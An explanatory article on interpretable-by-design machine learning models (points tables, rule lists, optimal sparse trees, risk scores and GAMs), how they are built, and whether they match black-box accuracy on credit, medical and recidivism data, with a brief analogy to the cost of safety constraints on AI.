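# Interpretable models, black-box accuracy and the prospects of safety-constrained AI

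## What is an interpretable-by-design model, and what is claimed for it?

Interpretable machine learning is the study of predictive models that people can read. A predictive model is a formula or procedure that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones, to predict things like whether a borrower will repay, whether a lump is malignant, or whether police will rearrest a released prisoner. Many such models are too complex for anyone to follow, and engineers have commonly assumed that accuracy requires this complexity. Since the 1990s, some researchers have argued that for decisions of this kind, readable models lose little accuracy. Their record is also relevant to the newer debate over restricting AI systems for safety. People who want such restrictions face a similar worry, that the systems will perform worse and users and money will go elsewhere.

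### One loan, decided two ways

In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), an American credit-scoring company, released a set of loan records and challenged researchers to produce an explainable model of who would default. Liu, Zhong and colleagues later fitted a seven-line points table to those records in *FasterRisk* (2022). The right-hand column below scores an invented applicant. She has an outside risk estimate of 68 (higher is better), a lender last checked her file two weeks ago, her accounts are 48 months old on average, she owes half of her revolving credit limit, and she has never fallen behind on 95% of her accounts.

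| Condition | Points | Applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Months since last credit inquiry: missing | −4 | 0 |
| Months since last credit inquiry: zero or missing | +2 | +2 |
| Revolving debt at most 37% of the limit | −2 | 0 |
| Outside risk estimate at most 70 | +2 | +2 |
| Outside risk estimate at most 78 | +2 | +2 |
| Average account age at most 60 months | +2 | +2 |
| At most 85% of accounts never delinquent | +2 | 0 |
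| **Score** | | **8** |

A second line converts scores to risks. A score of 2 means a 41.4% chance of default, 4 means 58.6%, 6 means 74.0% and 8 means 85.1%. A lender who refuses anyone above 50% would refuse this applicant, and she can work out why by hand. She can also work out that if she pays her debt down to a third of the limit, avoids new credit and lets her accounts age a little over a year, her score will fall to 2 and she will get the loan, provided the outside estimate has not dropped.

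Now suppose the lender uses gradient-boosted trees instead, a method that adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. The computer returns a figure, say 85%, and nobody can follow the arithmetic behind it. To give the applicant a reason, the lender runs a second program to explain the first. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes the two best-known programs of this sort. LIME fits a simple linear model to the complicated model's outputs around one case. SHAP uses a formula from cooperative game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs. The applicant might then be told "too many accounts open". That may be a fair summary, but the same model may approve somebody else with just as many accounts, as *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen,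 Lin and colleagues, 2018) points out.

### Black boxes and readable models

Both lenders use tabular data, which is arranged in rows and named columns, here with one row per applicant. Patient records and arrest histories have the same structure, but photographs and sound recordings do not, because a single pixel means nothing to a human reader on its own.

The boosted model is a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says a model can be a black box either because its function is too complicated for anyone to understand, as deep neural networks tend to be, or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, seems to be a black box only because it is secret. It uses more than 130 factors,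 but Rudin judges from its documentation that people could follow it if the company published it. Secret models are harder to check, because outsiders may not even be able to query them, whereas they can see which inputs a complicated public model uses and examine its workings. Secrecy also gives owners a motive to complicate their models, since a rival could easily reconstruct a very simple one.

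LIME and SHAP produce post hoc explanations, which are separate accounts, made after training, of what a black box seems to rely on. The points table needs no such account because it is an interpretable-by-design model, one restricted in form so that people can read how it reaches each prediction. Rudin declines to give a general definition and says that what counts as readable depends on the field. In her account, the builder has usually limited the model's form so that it is useful to someone or consistent with something known about the subject, for instance that a longer record of missed payments should never lower the estimated risk.

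Besides points tables, three forms are common in work on tabular data. A rule list is a chain of if-then statements. Rudin gives one, fitted to records from Florida, that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, anyone with more than three priors, and nobody else. A sparse decision tree is a flow chart with few branches. It might first test whether the outside risk estimate is above 70 and then, depending on the result, test debt or late payments. A generalized additive model (GAM) has one curve for each input and adds up the heights of the curves. Chen and colleagues built a model similar to a GAM for the FICO loans, sorting 23 inputs into ten small groups. Its curve for the outside risk estimate changes in steps. An estimate of 63 or less adds 1.799 points, one between 71 and 75 adds 0.269, and one above 80 subtracts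 1.094.

None of these forms guarantees that a person can read the result. Rudin complains that older tree-building methods may use 200 conditions where five would do as well, and she cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. But readability comes in degrees, and a model can be readable to the person it affects without being readable as a whole. For example, a lender could keep a list of several hundred grounds for refusal, too long to take in, and still show each rejected applicant the one ground that applied to her, which would be a true and complete reason for the refusal.

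### Measuring accuracy

Researchers usually compare a points table with a boosted model on yes-or-no outcomes using the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to a randomly chosen case where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1.

Suppose that two of five past borrowers defaulted, with scores of 8 and 4 on the points table, and three repaid, with scores of 6, 2 and −2. There are six ways to pair a defaulter with a repayer, and the table orders a pair correctly if the defaulter has the higher score. The defaulter with 8 points scored higher than all three repayers, and the one with 4 scored higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the correct order, which gives an AUC of 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half. Researchers usually compute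 the AUC on cases they kept out of training, because a model can look good on cases it has already seen. For example, Liu and colleagues' five-line score for whether a breast lesion is malignant had an AUC of 0.853 on patients kept out of training.

A gap of 0.01 in AUC between two models means that the better one orders about one more pair in every hundred correctly. Whether that is a lot depends on the stakes of the decision. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if a lender doubled every score in the table or if a model put every borrower's risk 20 points too high.

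### The parity claim

Rudin's essay (journal version 2019) is the standard statement of the case for readable models, and its wording is more careful than its title. She argues that deep networks, random forests and boosted trees often do no significantly better than logistic regression or a rule list when the data are structured, the features are meaningful and the analyst has prepared the data. We call this the parity claim.

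A good deal rests on the conditions. "Structured" means tabular, more or less. "Meaningful" means that each column already stands for something a person in the field would recognise, such as months since the last missed payment. Rudin does not extend the claim to pixels or sound files, and says plainly that for images and speech the choice of algorithm affects performance. (For images she makes a more modest claim, that designers can build some forms of readability into a neural network without losing accuracy.)

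The remaining condition is that the analyst must repeatedly fit a model, read it to find problems in the data, repair the data and fit again. Rudin came to this view while helping to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Reading the models and reworking the data improved performance significantly, exposed false assumptions about where the data came from, and eventually led to sparse models that were the most accurate the team found. In cases like this, she says, interpretability improves accuracy rather than reducing it.

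This last condition makes the claim harder to test. Most published comparisons run every method once on a fixed dataset, which leaves out the repeated refinement of the data that is supposed to give readable models their advantage. But a defender of the claim can blame any poor result on an analyst who did not refine the data enough, and a lender could use a readable model to clean the data and then train a black box on the result. A fair test would give both methods the same cleaned data.

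The word "often" also qualifies the claim. Rudin allows that some high-stakes decision might require a complete black box, but writes, "As of yet, I have not encountered such an application." Her list of fields covers healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability and financial risk. Her years of work on such problems give this some weight, but it is one researcher's experience rather than a survey, and her speciality is building interpretable models. She also co-authored both of the loan models described above. She argues, fairly, that the published evidence on the other side is skewed because journals and conferences tend to reject papers that report little or no gain, which rewards authors for tuning their own method well and its rivals badly.

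Rudin later stated the claim with fewer hedges. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, says it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box. In slides from November 2021, hosted by the Philadelphia Fed, she states flatly that most methods, including sparse models, are equally accurate for tabular data. The essay's version is the one worth testing because it specifies where the claim should hold.

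### The chart without data

Rudin directed much of the argument at a chart from a programme on explainable AI run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA invited bids for the programme in August 2016. In its announcement, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), it asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning usually the most accurate and least explainable, and decision trees the reverse. The statistician Leo Breiman had argued in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity tend to conflict, but the programme gave the idea a memorable form. The day after the announcement, Gunning (2016) showed bidders the chart in slides also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. It plotted families of methods with accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal, sloping down from deep learning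 to decision trees.

Rudin objects that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. It appears to compare several algorithms on one fixed dataset, which is not how analysts work on a real problem. She also doubts that anyone would defend the comparison it implies between a tree-building algorithm from 1984 and a deep network from 2018.

DARPA's side hardly disputes the first point. Gunning's slides label the explainability in the chart "notional", and *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, calls the whole graph notional while repeating that there seems to be a tension. A notional chart is a poor reason to believe in a trade-off, but that doesn't show there isn't one. The two sides also had different problems in mind. DARPA wanted bidders to work on identifying events in video and other mixed media, and on the decisions of simulated autonomous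 vehicles. Rudin's claims mostly don't cover these problems. DARPA also proposed to fund interpretable models as one of three approaches, and it cited a rule-list method that Rudin had helped to invent. Nine years later, Garouani and colleagues still described the trade-off as a matter of debate.

### From readable models to restricted AI

A safety-constrained AI system is one whose developers have restricted its design or permitted behaviour so that people can check or limit what it does. Examples include a software agent that must ask a person before it deletes files and a model whose developers gave up some capability to keep its reasoning understandable. The alignment tax is the capability, speed or money that developers give up for safety.

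The analogy with readable models goes as follows.

1. A points table is a model under a restriction, which people impose so that they can check it. Safety constraints on AI serve a similar purpose.
2. If the parity claim is right, the restriction costs little or no accuracy on tabular data, although many experts expected it to.
3. Experts who expect a large alignment tax may therefore be mistaken as well.
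4. Opaque models spread anyway, including into courts and hospitals. Even a very small tax may not be enough to keep restricted systems in use.

The third step is the weakest, because Rudin's conditions limit the parity claim to data with meaningful columns, and an AI system that reads raw text or looks at images doesn't work with such data. Supporting this step would require either an explanation of parity that also applies to such systems or separate evidence of how restrictions affect their performance. Even on tabular data, a readable model could match a black box's accuracy in tests and still fail to help the clerk or doctor who uses it.

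The fourth step depends on why opaque models spread. Rudin's explanation is largely that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if a free, readable model worked equally well. She sees policy as the only way around this obstacle. If she is right, the precedent is discouraging for safety-constrained AI only to the extent that safety restrictions take away what the developer has to sell, as publishing a seven-line table would.

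## How is an accurate interpretable model built?

A three-rule list is easy to write, but finding the most accurate one can require ruling out millions of others. Researchers have worked on this kind of search since the 1990s. The search matters to the parity claim because a badly built interpretable model may be less accurate than a black box that a well-built one would have matched.

### The price of one more rule

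Rudin sets out the basic task as making a single number as small as possible:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

A model's size is the number of rules in a rule list or the number of leaves in a tree, where leaves are the end points that give the predictions. The builder chooses λ (lambda), the extra error they would accept to make the model one unit smaller. At λ = 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it corrects the predictions for at least 1% of the training cases.

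Suppose a three-rule list gets 33.5% of cases wrong and a ten-leaf tree gets 32.5% wrong. At λ = 0.01 the list scores 0.335 + 0.03 = 0.365 and the tree scores 0.325 + 0.10 = 0.425. Lower scores are better, so the list is preferred even though it makes more errors. The tree has seven more leaves than the list has rules and is only one percentage point more accurate, so it would be preferred only if λ were below about 0.0014. The data don't determine λ. A hospital might choose a high value to get a model that fits on a card nurses can carry, while a bank with a computer on every desk might choose a low one.

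### Where greedy methods go wrong

The best-known method of building a tree doesn't minimise this number or any other measure of the whole tree. CART, which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, works from the top down. It tries every available question, keeps the one that best separates the outcomes, and then does the same within each branch. Afterwards it prunes branches that help little. Computer scientists call this method greedy because it takes whichever step looks best at the moment and never changes an earlier question.

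A greedy method can miss a simple pattern. For example, a side effect might occur in patients who take exactly one of two drugs, because the drugs cancel each other out when taken together. Say half the patients take each drug, independently of the other. If CART splits on either drug first, half the patients in each branch have the side effect, so the split looks useless. CART may then start with an irrelevant column that looks slightly better by chance. Yet a tree with four leaves that splits on both drugs would be right every time. On Monk 2, a standard test dataset, CART builds a tree with 16 leaves, while the tree with the best balance of accuracy and size has nine, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021).

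Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that he was grading CART, which is only one algorithm for building trees. A good tree may exist that CART could not find, and computers in 1984 were too slow to search for it. Her logic is sound, so a study that uses CART as its only interpretable model can make interpretable models look less accurate than they are. How much less depends on how accurate the models found by better methods are.

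### Searching every rule list

CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, finds the rule list with the lowest score and proves that no other list beats it. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) tested it on the records of 6,907 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The rearrest list given earlier came from this test. They first generated about 122 candidate conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". There are nearly 1.8 million ways to choose and order three of these, and about 25 billion ways for five.

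CORELS uses a technique called branch and bound to avoid checking most possible rule lists. It builds lists one rule at a time, and for each unfinished list it calculates a score that no completed version could beat. If that score is no better than the score of the best complete list found so far, CORELS discards the unfinished list and every list that extends it.

This works because the first rule that fits a person determines the prediction, so later rules cannot correct the mistakes of earlier ones. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best list so far scores 0.365. If the first two rules of an unfinished list misclassify 35% of all cases, its score will be at least 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37, however well later rules classify the remaining cases, so CORELS can discard it. If the two rules misclassify 34%, the minimum is 0.36, and the list might still beat the best score without more rules. But a third rule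 would raise the minimum to 0.37, so CORELS can discard all longer versions.

Several other shortcuts cut the search further:

- A rule that classifies less than a share λ of the cases correctly costs more than it gains, so the best list cannot contain it.
- Two unfinished lists with the same conditions in a different order cover the same people. CORELS keeps only the more accurate order.
- If two people have identical records and only one was rearrested, every possible model gets one of them wrong. CORELS counts these unavoidable errors in advance.

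CORELS found the best list for the Florida records in about a second and took about a minute to prove that it was the best. Angelino and colleagues then removed the shortcuts one at a time. The search took about 13 times as long without the check on the penalty a further rule would add, and about eight times as long without the comparison of orderings. Without the count of unavoidable errors, it filled some 250 gigabytes of memory and never finished. The search also takes longer when λ, the penalty per rule, is smaller, because more long lists could still turn out to be the best. On records of police searches in New York, with 46 candidate conditions, a run took under a second at λ = 0.04, 70 seconds at 0.01 and nearly half an hour at 0.0025.

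CORELS's proof of optimality is useful mainly when a model does badly. The builder then knows that the fault lies in the candidate conditions, the choice of λ or the decision to use a rule list at all, whereas a poor list from a greedy method may only mean that the search missed a better one. But the proof covers only the training data, and a list that is optimal there may not be the best on new cases. On the Florida data, the optimal lists were about as accurate on new cases as COMPAS but had no statistically significant advantage over CART.

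### Optimal trees

Trees are harder to search than lists because both answers to a question can lead to further questions. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with GOSDT (pronounced "ghost"), an algorithm that minimises training error plus λ times the number of leaves. The best way to finish a branch depends only on which cases have reached it, and different series of questions often lead to the same group of cases, so GOSDT solves the problem for each group once and reuses the answer.

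GOSDT keeps an upper and a lower limit on the score for every group. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a lender's records, with 14% of all records being borrowers who repaid and 6% borrowers who defaulted. A single leaf that predicts repayment for the whole group adds 0.06 for errors and 0.01 for the leaf, or 0.07 in total. Dividing the group would take at least two leaves, which add 0.02. Suppose also that some borrowers in the group have identical records but different outcomes, so any tree must make errors on at least 5.5% of all records. The divided group would then add at least 0.075, so GOSDT leaves it whole and doesn't search the many subtrees that could have replaced the single leaf.

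Numerical variables, such as debt, require the most computation because a tree could divide borrowers at any value. Some earlier programs saved time by ignoring cut-offs between neighbouring cases with the same outcome, but Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which this shortcut lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. GOSDT can consider every cut-off, but it slows down as their number grows. If the user stops it early, it reports how far the current tree could be from the best one.

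As of 2021, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the best methods of this type could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no columns within about ten minutes. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) describes a later version of GOSDT that first trains a boosted black box and uses it to guess which parts of the search to skip. A wrong guess could exclude the best tree, but the search is much faster, and the finished tree doesn't need the black box. Rudin now says that accurate, sparse trees take seconds or minutes to find even on large datasets.

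### Points in whole numbers

Doctors were using points tables long before computers could optimise them. A panel of experts chose the entries for CHADS₂, a score for the risk of stroke. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. The risk is 1.9% for a patient with no points and 18.2% for one with all six.

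The usual alternative to an expert panel is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Rounding the weights can badly distort the model. If three conditions each have a weight of 0.4, all three round to zero and drop out of the table, even though a patient with all three has more than three times the odds of the outcome as a patient with none.

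In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) use an algorithm called RiskSLIM to search directly for the best whole-number points. They keep the penalty on size (the number of conditions that carry any points) but replace the error rate with logistic loss, which depends on the probability the model assigned to what actually happened. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90%, and 2.3 if it was 10%. The table therefore has to produce sensible probabilities as well as correct yes-or-no answers.

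With 20 conditions and between −5 and 5 points for each, there are more than 10²⁰ possible tables. RiskSLIM narrows them down with the cutting-plane method. Plotted against the points, the loss forms a bowl, and a flat plane that touches the bowl at one spot never rises above it. Several planes make a rough copy of the bowl, which the computer can evaluate without going back to the patient records. In the basic method, the computer finds the table with the lowest total of loss and size penalty on the copy, calculates its true loss, adds a plane at that spot and repeats. Because the copy is never above the bowl, no table's true total can be lower than the lowest total on the copy. Once a table's true total equals that minimum, the computer has proved the table optimal.

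But finding the best whole-number table on the copy gets harder as the planes accumulate. On an artificial dataset with 50,000 cases and 20 inputs, the basic method stalled at the 86th round and had only a poor table after six hours. RiskSLIM avoids this by allowing fractions during the search. If the best answer gives diabetes 2.4 points, it divides the problem in two, with at most 2 points for diabetes in one part and at least 3 in the other. It drops a part once it can tell that no table there will beat one it already has, and it adds a plane only when an answer comes out in whole numbers. On the same dataset, RiskSLIM found a good table in nine minutes and the best one in just under four hours. Ustun and Rudin report that many real datasets take minutes.

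The builder can also require, for instance, that a table have at most five conditions, or that it include high blood pressure if it includes sex. RiskSLIM finds the best table under each set of requirements, so a hospital can see how much each requirement worsens the fit to the training data before deciding whether to insist on it.

### Adding up curves

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) doesn't have to be small. It is a GAM, a sum of curves, and it may have dozens of them. For a yes-or-no outcome the formula is:

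log-odds = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms of the form f(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each x is an input and each f is a curve. The log-odds is another way of writing a probability, in which 0 means 50% and higher numbers mean a higher risk. Suppose the baseline is −1.0, a borrower's outside risk estimate adds 0.8, her debt adds 0.5, and the age of her accounts subtracts 0.1. The total is 0.2, or a 55% chance of default.

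The computer learns the curves by boosting, which means correcting errors in many small steps. It starts with flat curves, so every borrower gets the same prediction, and measures how far off each prediction is. Then it fits a very small tree to those errors using only one input, such as debt, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the debt curve. It recalculates the errors before doing the same for account age and each of the other inputs, then repeats the whole cycle, often hundreds or thousands of times. Because each tree uses a single input, the computer can then add up all the debt trees to make one stepped curve. This is impossible with ordinary gradient-boosted trees, because one tree may use debt, account age and late payments together.

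The effect of one input can depend on another. Heavy debt, for example, may be more worrying in someone who has just applied for more credit. After learning the single curves, the computer checks how much of the remaining error each pair of inputs could explain. It keeps the best few pairs and learns a grid of values for each, which people can view as a coloured map. If the pair of debt and recent applications adds 0.3 to our borrower's log-odds, they rise to 0.5 and her risk rises to 62%.

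Boosting is also greedy, since each step only reduces the errors that remain. But it returns to every curve many times and can correct earlier steps, while CART never revises its first split. There is no proof that an EBM is the best possible model, and the basic method doesn't penalize extra inputs, so a dataset with 100 columns produces 100 curves, which are much harder to understand than a seven-line table.

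### What construction costs

Finding the best tree or points table is NP-hard. Computer scientists know of no algorithm that solves every such problem quickly, and most doubt that one exists. On some datasets the search could take impractically long. CORELS, GOSDT and RiskSLIM succeed because many real datasets are easier to solve than the worst case, but none of them is guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time with hundreds of columns and a low λ.

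People's time may be the larger expense. Someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as readable and help prepare meaningful columns, and Rudin says that many organisations have no analysts trained to build such models. One of her medical collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables by hand to find a good points table, and RiskSLIM then helped with the task. She argues that for high-stakes decisions this effort costs less than a flawed model would. That may well be true overall, but the lender pays for the analysts, while much of the harm from a flawed model falls on the applicants it wrongly turns down.

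Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared methods for building interpretable models on 216 real datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which they believe is the most extensive study of its kind. They count 16 methods, nine for predicting quantities (regression) and seven for predicting yes-or-no outcomes (classification), with four, including EBMs, in both groups. The ranking in regression was clear. EBMs came first, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula using operations such as multiplication and logarithms, did about as well on raw scores. Plain linear models came near the bottom.

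The classification methods had no stable ranking. EBMs had a slight lead and a simple method called naive Bayes did badly, but the rest overlapped, and the researchers could not reliably predict the most accurate method from a dataset's size, balance or other traits. Default, rearrest and diagnosis are all yes-or-no questions, so a builder in these fields has to try several methods. The study doesn't compare any of these methods with black boxes. The overlapping classifiers might all be as accurate as boosted trees or all be much less accurate, so these results can't settle the parity claim.

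They do bear on the complaint about CART. GOSDT produced much smaller trees than a standard greedy method, but its predictions were slightly worse. Together with the Florida result, this suggests that optimisation has so far reduced the size of trees more than it has improved their accuracy. The settings may partly explain this. Billa and colleagues did not try values of λ below 0.01 for GOSDT, so every extra leaf had to correct at least 1% of the training cases. The greedy trees had limits on depth and leaf size but no penalty for each leaf.

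GOSDT also took about 100 times as long to train as the greedy trees. Billa and colleagues call this extra training time an "interpretability tax" and find that flexible models such as EBMs also take longer to train. The name is a little misleading, because they compared these models with simpler interpretable models, not with black boxes. The extra time was also small in absolute terms, since they limited each final training run to five minutes on one processor core. A lender who refits a model every month would hardly notice the delay, though it might matter to a company that retrains all day.

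## Do interpretable models match black boxes on high-stakes tabular data?

In the best-known tests on medical, credit and arrest records, the best interpretable model has come within about 0.01 of the best black box in AUC, and has sometimes beaten it. GAMs usually keep up with black boxes, but plain logistic regression and single trees often fall behind unless someone has prepared the columns for them. Much of the evidence comes from small datasets, and advocates of interpretable models produced a good deal of it.

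### Pneumonia and the asthma rule

In the oldest of these tests, interpretable models at first did worse than black boxes. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the test in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

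The project nevertheless decided not to use the network on patients. A rule-learning program the researchers were also testing had found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. Sending asthmatics home because a model had learned this pattern would have denied them the care that kept their death rate low.

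The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to repair it, such as removing the asthma column or retraining it without asthmatics. But they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually prompt care, and the network might then have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

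So the researchers gave up some accuracy to get a model they could check. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the pneumonia datasets with a better interpretable model, a GAM with a few two-input terms, the same kind of model as an EBM. The dataset had 46 columns and covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using a dataset with hundreds of thousands of patients and thousands of columns. The AUCs were as follows.

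| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with two-input terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GAM with two-input terms came first on pneumonia and effectively tied for first on returning patients. Its lead on pneumonia means little, because the test group probably included only about 470 deaths, and with so few, chance can easily move an AUC by 0.01. The result for returning patients is more reliable because the dataset is much larger, and logistic regression was clearly behind on that task, by 0.03.

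The 0.09 gap from the 1990s came from a different pneumonia dataset than the one Caruana and colleagues reused. On the reused dataset, the old network had led logistic regression by only about 0.02. Their table doesn't include a neural network, but adding 0.02 to logistic regression's score gives roughly 0.863, slightly more than the GAM achieved. The GAM therefore seems to have closed most of a small gap, but the study doesn't show whether it could have closed the 0.09 gap.

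The new model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care. A doctor can see such patterns in the model's curves and redraw them. Doing so would probably lower the model's AUC on the old records, because asthmatics in those records survived more often. The AUC measures how well a model predicts deaths among patients who received the usual care. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know the risk without that care, which a model can underestimate because of the same patterns that raise its AUC.

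### The FICO challenge

The FICO loan records introduced earlier cover about 10,000 applications for credit secured on the applicant's home. Entrants had to predict whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. About half did, because the records came from people already considered at risk. A team mostly from Duke University, including Rudin, entered the GAM-like model with ten groups of inputs.

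Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) give the full comparison in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*. They divided the records into ten parts and tested each model on every part after training it on the other nine. They ran most of the models on both the original 23 columns and a version that replaced these with yes-or-no columns, such as whether the outside risk estimate was below 64. The Duke model needs yes-or-no columns, and the team let the other models use them too.

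| Model | AUC, original columns | AUC, yes-or-no columns | Accuracy, yes-or-no columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke model | – | 0.806 | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 | 73.1% |
| XGBoost (gradient-boosted trees) | 0.782 | 0.800 | 73.2% |
| Neural network, two layers | 0.750 | 0.800 | 73.1% |
| CART | 0.757 | 0.771 | 71.2% |
| Random forest | 0.744 | 0.757 | 69.7% |

With the yes-or-no columns, the AUCs of the top four models are within 0.006 of one another. Each model's AUC varied much more than that from one test part to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.025, so the result is best read as a tie. Unlike the others, the Duke model was constrained so that a worse record in certain columns could never lower the estimated risk, and this did not visibly reduce its AUC.

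On the original columns, by contrast, the best black box, XGBoost, trails the Duke model by 0.024, and the neural network trails it by 0.056. But converting a column to yes-or-no values adds no information, and XGBoost can learn its own cut-offs. If the conversion improved its predictions, XGBoost had probably been fitting noise in the training data, and better settings might have prevented this. A comparison that used only the black boxes trained on the original columns would test the Duke model against weak baselines.

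Logistic regression gained even more from the new columns, rising by 0.030 to match XGBoost. This supports Rudin's point that preparing the data can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Black boxes also benefit from the same preparation, so the result is a tie between the two kinds of model.

A team from IBM won the challenge, and one from New York University came second. The Duke team received a separate recognition award. According to FICO's announcement, the winning team scored highest in a test of how useful its explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field but could not see the model's prediction. The test also took into account how long the explanations took to read. The prize is therefore weak evidence about accuracy. In the Duke comparison, a rule-learning method that IBM researchers had published in 2018 was 71.1% accurate, below both the Duke model and XGBoost.

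Chen and colleagues noted in their original entry that FICO's guidelines asked only for explanations, not for a model that people could read from end to end, and that FICO might prefer to keep its model secret. They suspected that their entry had served FICO's customers better than it served FICO. FICO concluded from the contest that complex algorithms can be explained, while the Duke team concluded that lenders may not need them.

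### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example is a three-rule list built from Broward County data, which predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a model that uses far more factors.

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes a 2018 study in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County. Participants, most of whom had no training in criminal justice, predicted recidivism correctly 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also fitted a logistic regression that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, and it was right about 67% of the time. A more flexible black box trained on seven inputs did no better than COMPAS.

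None of these figures is high. In the version of the data described in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), about 45.5% of the defendants reoffended. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would therefore be right 54.5% of the time, only about ten percentage points less often than COMPAS.

These results are good evidence that COMPAS's accuracy doesn't justify paying for it. They are less useful as a test of the parity claim, because COMPAS may be secret rather than complicated. Its makers also didn't design it specifically for Broward County, whereas researchers fitted the rule list and the two-input model to that county's records. A local model has an advantage over an imported one even if both are equally simple.

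Dressel and Farid's flexible model is a fairer comparison because they trained it on the same defendants. But seven inputs give a complicated model few patterns to find, and *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* uses a version of the data with only six. Records of employment, housing or drug treatment might contain patterns that a three-rule model would miss. Rudin cites other studies in which standard and interpretable methods were about equally accurate for many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending, so the Florida result is probably not a fluke.

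### What happens when advocates don't choose the cases

Rudin and Caruana both develop interpretable models, and advocates naturally talk about the cases that turned out well. A systematic review reduces this problem because reviewers decide in advance which studies to include and count all of them.

The best-known review of this kind in medicine is *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models*, by Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues (2019). They found 71 studies containing 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning. In the 145 comparisons they judged to be at low risk of bias, the two performed equally well on average. In the other 137, where the risk of bias was higher, machine learning's average advantage was enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81.

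This result is striking because logistic regression is one of the simplest interpretable models and did worse than GAMs in Caruana's tests. But Christodoulou and colleagues counted single decision trees as machine learning, although people can often read them, and weak trees would have lowered the machine-learning average. The median study also had only 1,250 patients. Complicated models generally need more data than simple ones, so the review shows only that they offered no benefit in the studies doctors were typically running.

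A more recent review covers a stronger interpretable model, the generalised additive model (GAM). In *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025) collected every comparison of GAMs and neural networks they could find in the peer-reviewed literature up to November 2024, a total of 143 papers and 430 datasets. The original researchers judged the neural network better on 27% of the datasets, the GAM better on 19%, and the two tied on 9%. They gave no clear verdict on the rest, often because they were more interested in a third method. When Doohan and colleagues analysed the reported scores directly, neither type of model was consistently ahead.

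Here too, the neural networks were often weak. Where researchers reported the number of hidden layers, 70% of datasets had a network with just one. Where they gave enough detail to count the network's parameters beyond the input layer, the median was 21. The median dataset had 1,400 rows and seven input columns. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets with more rows and more columns, which is consistent with small datasets having limited them, although this advantage shrank over the years. Only 25 of the 430 datasets came from health research, and nearly half came from environmental and agricultural science, so the review provides little evidence about high-stakes decisions.

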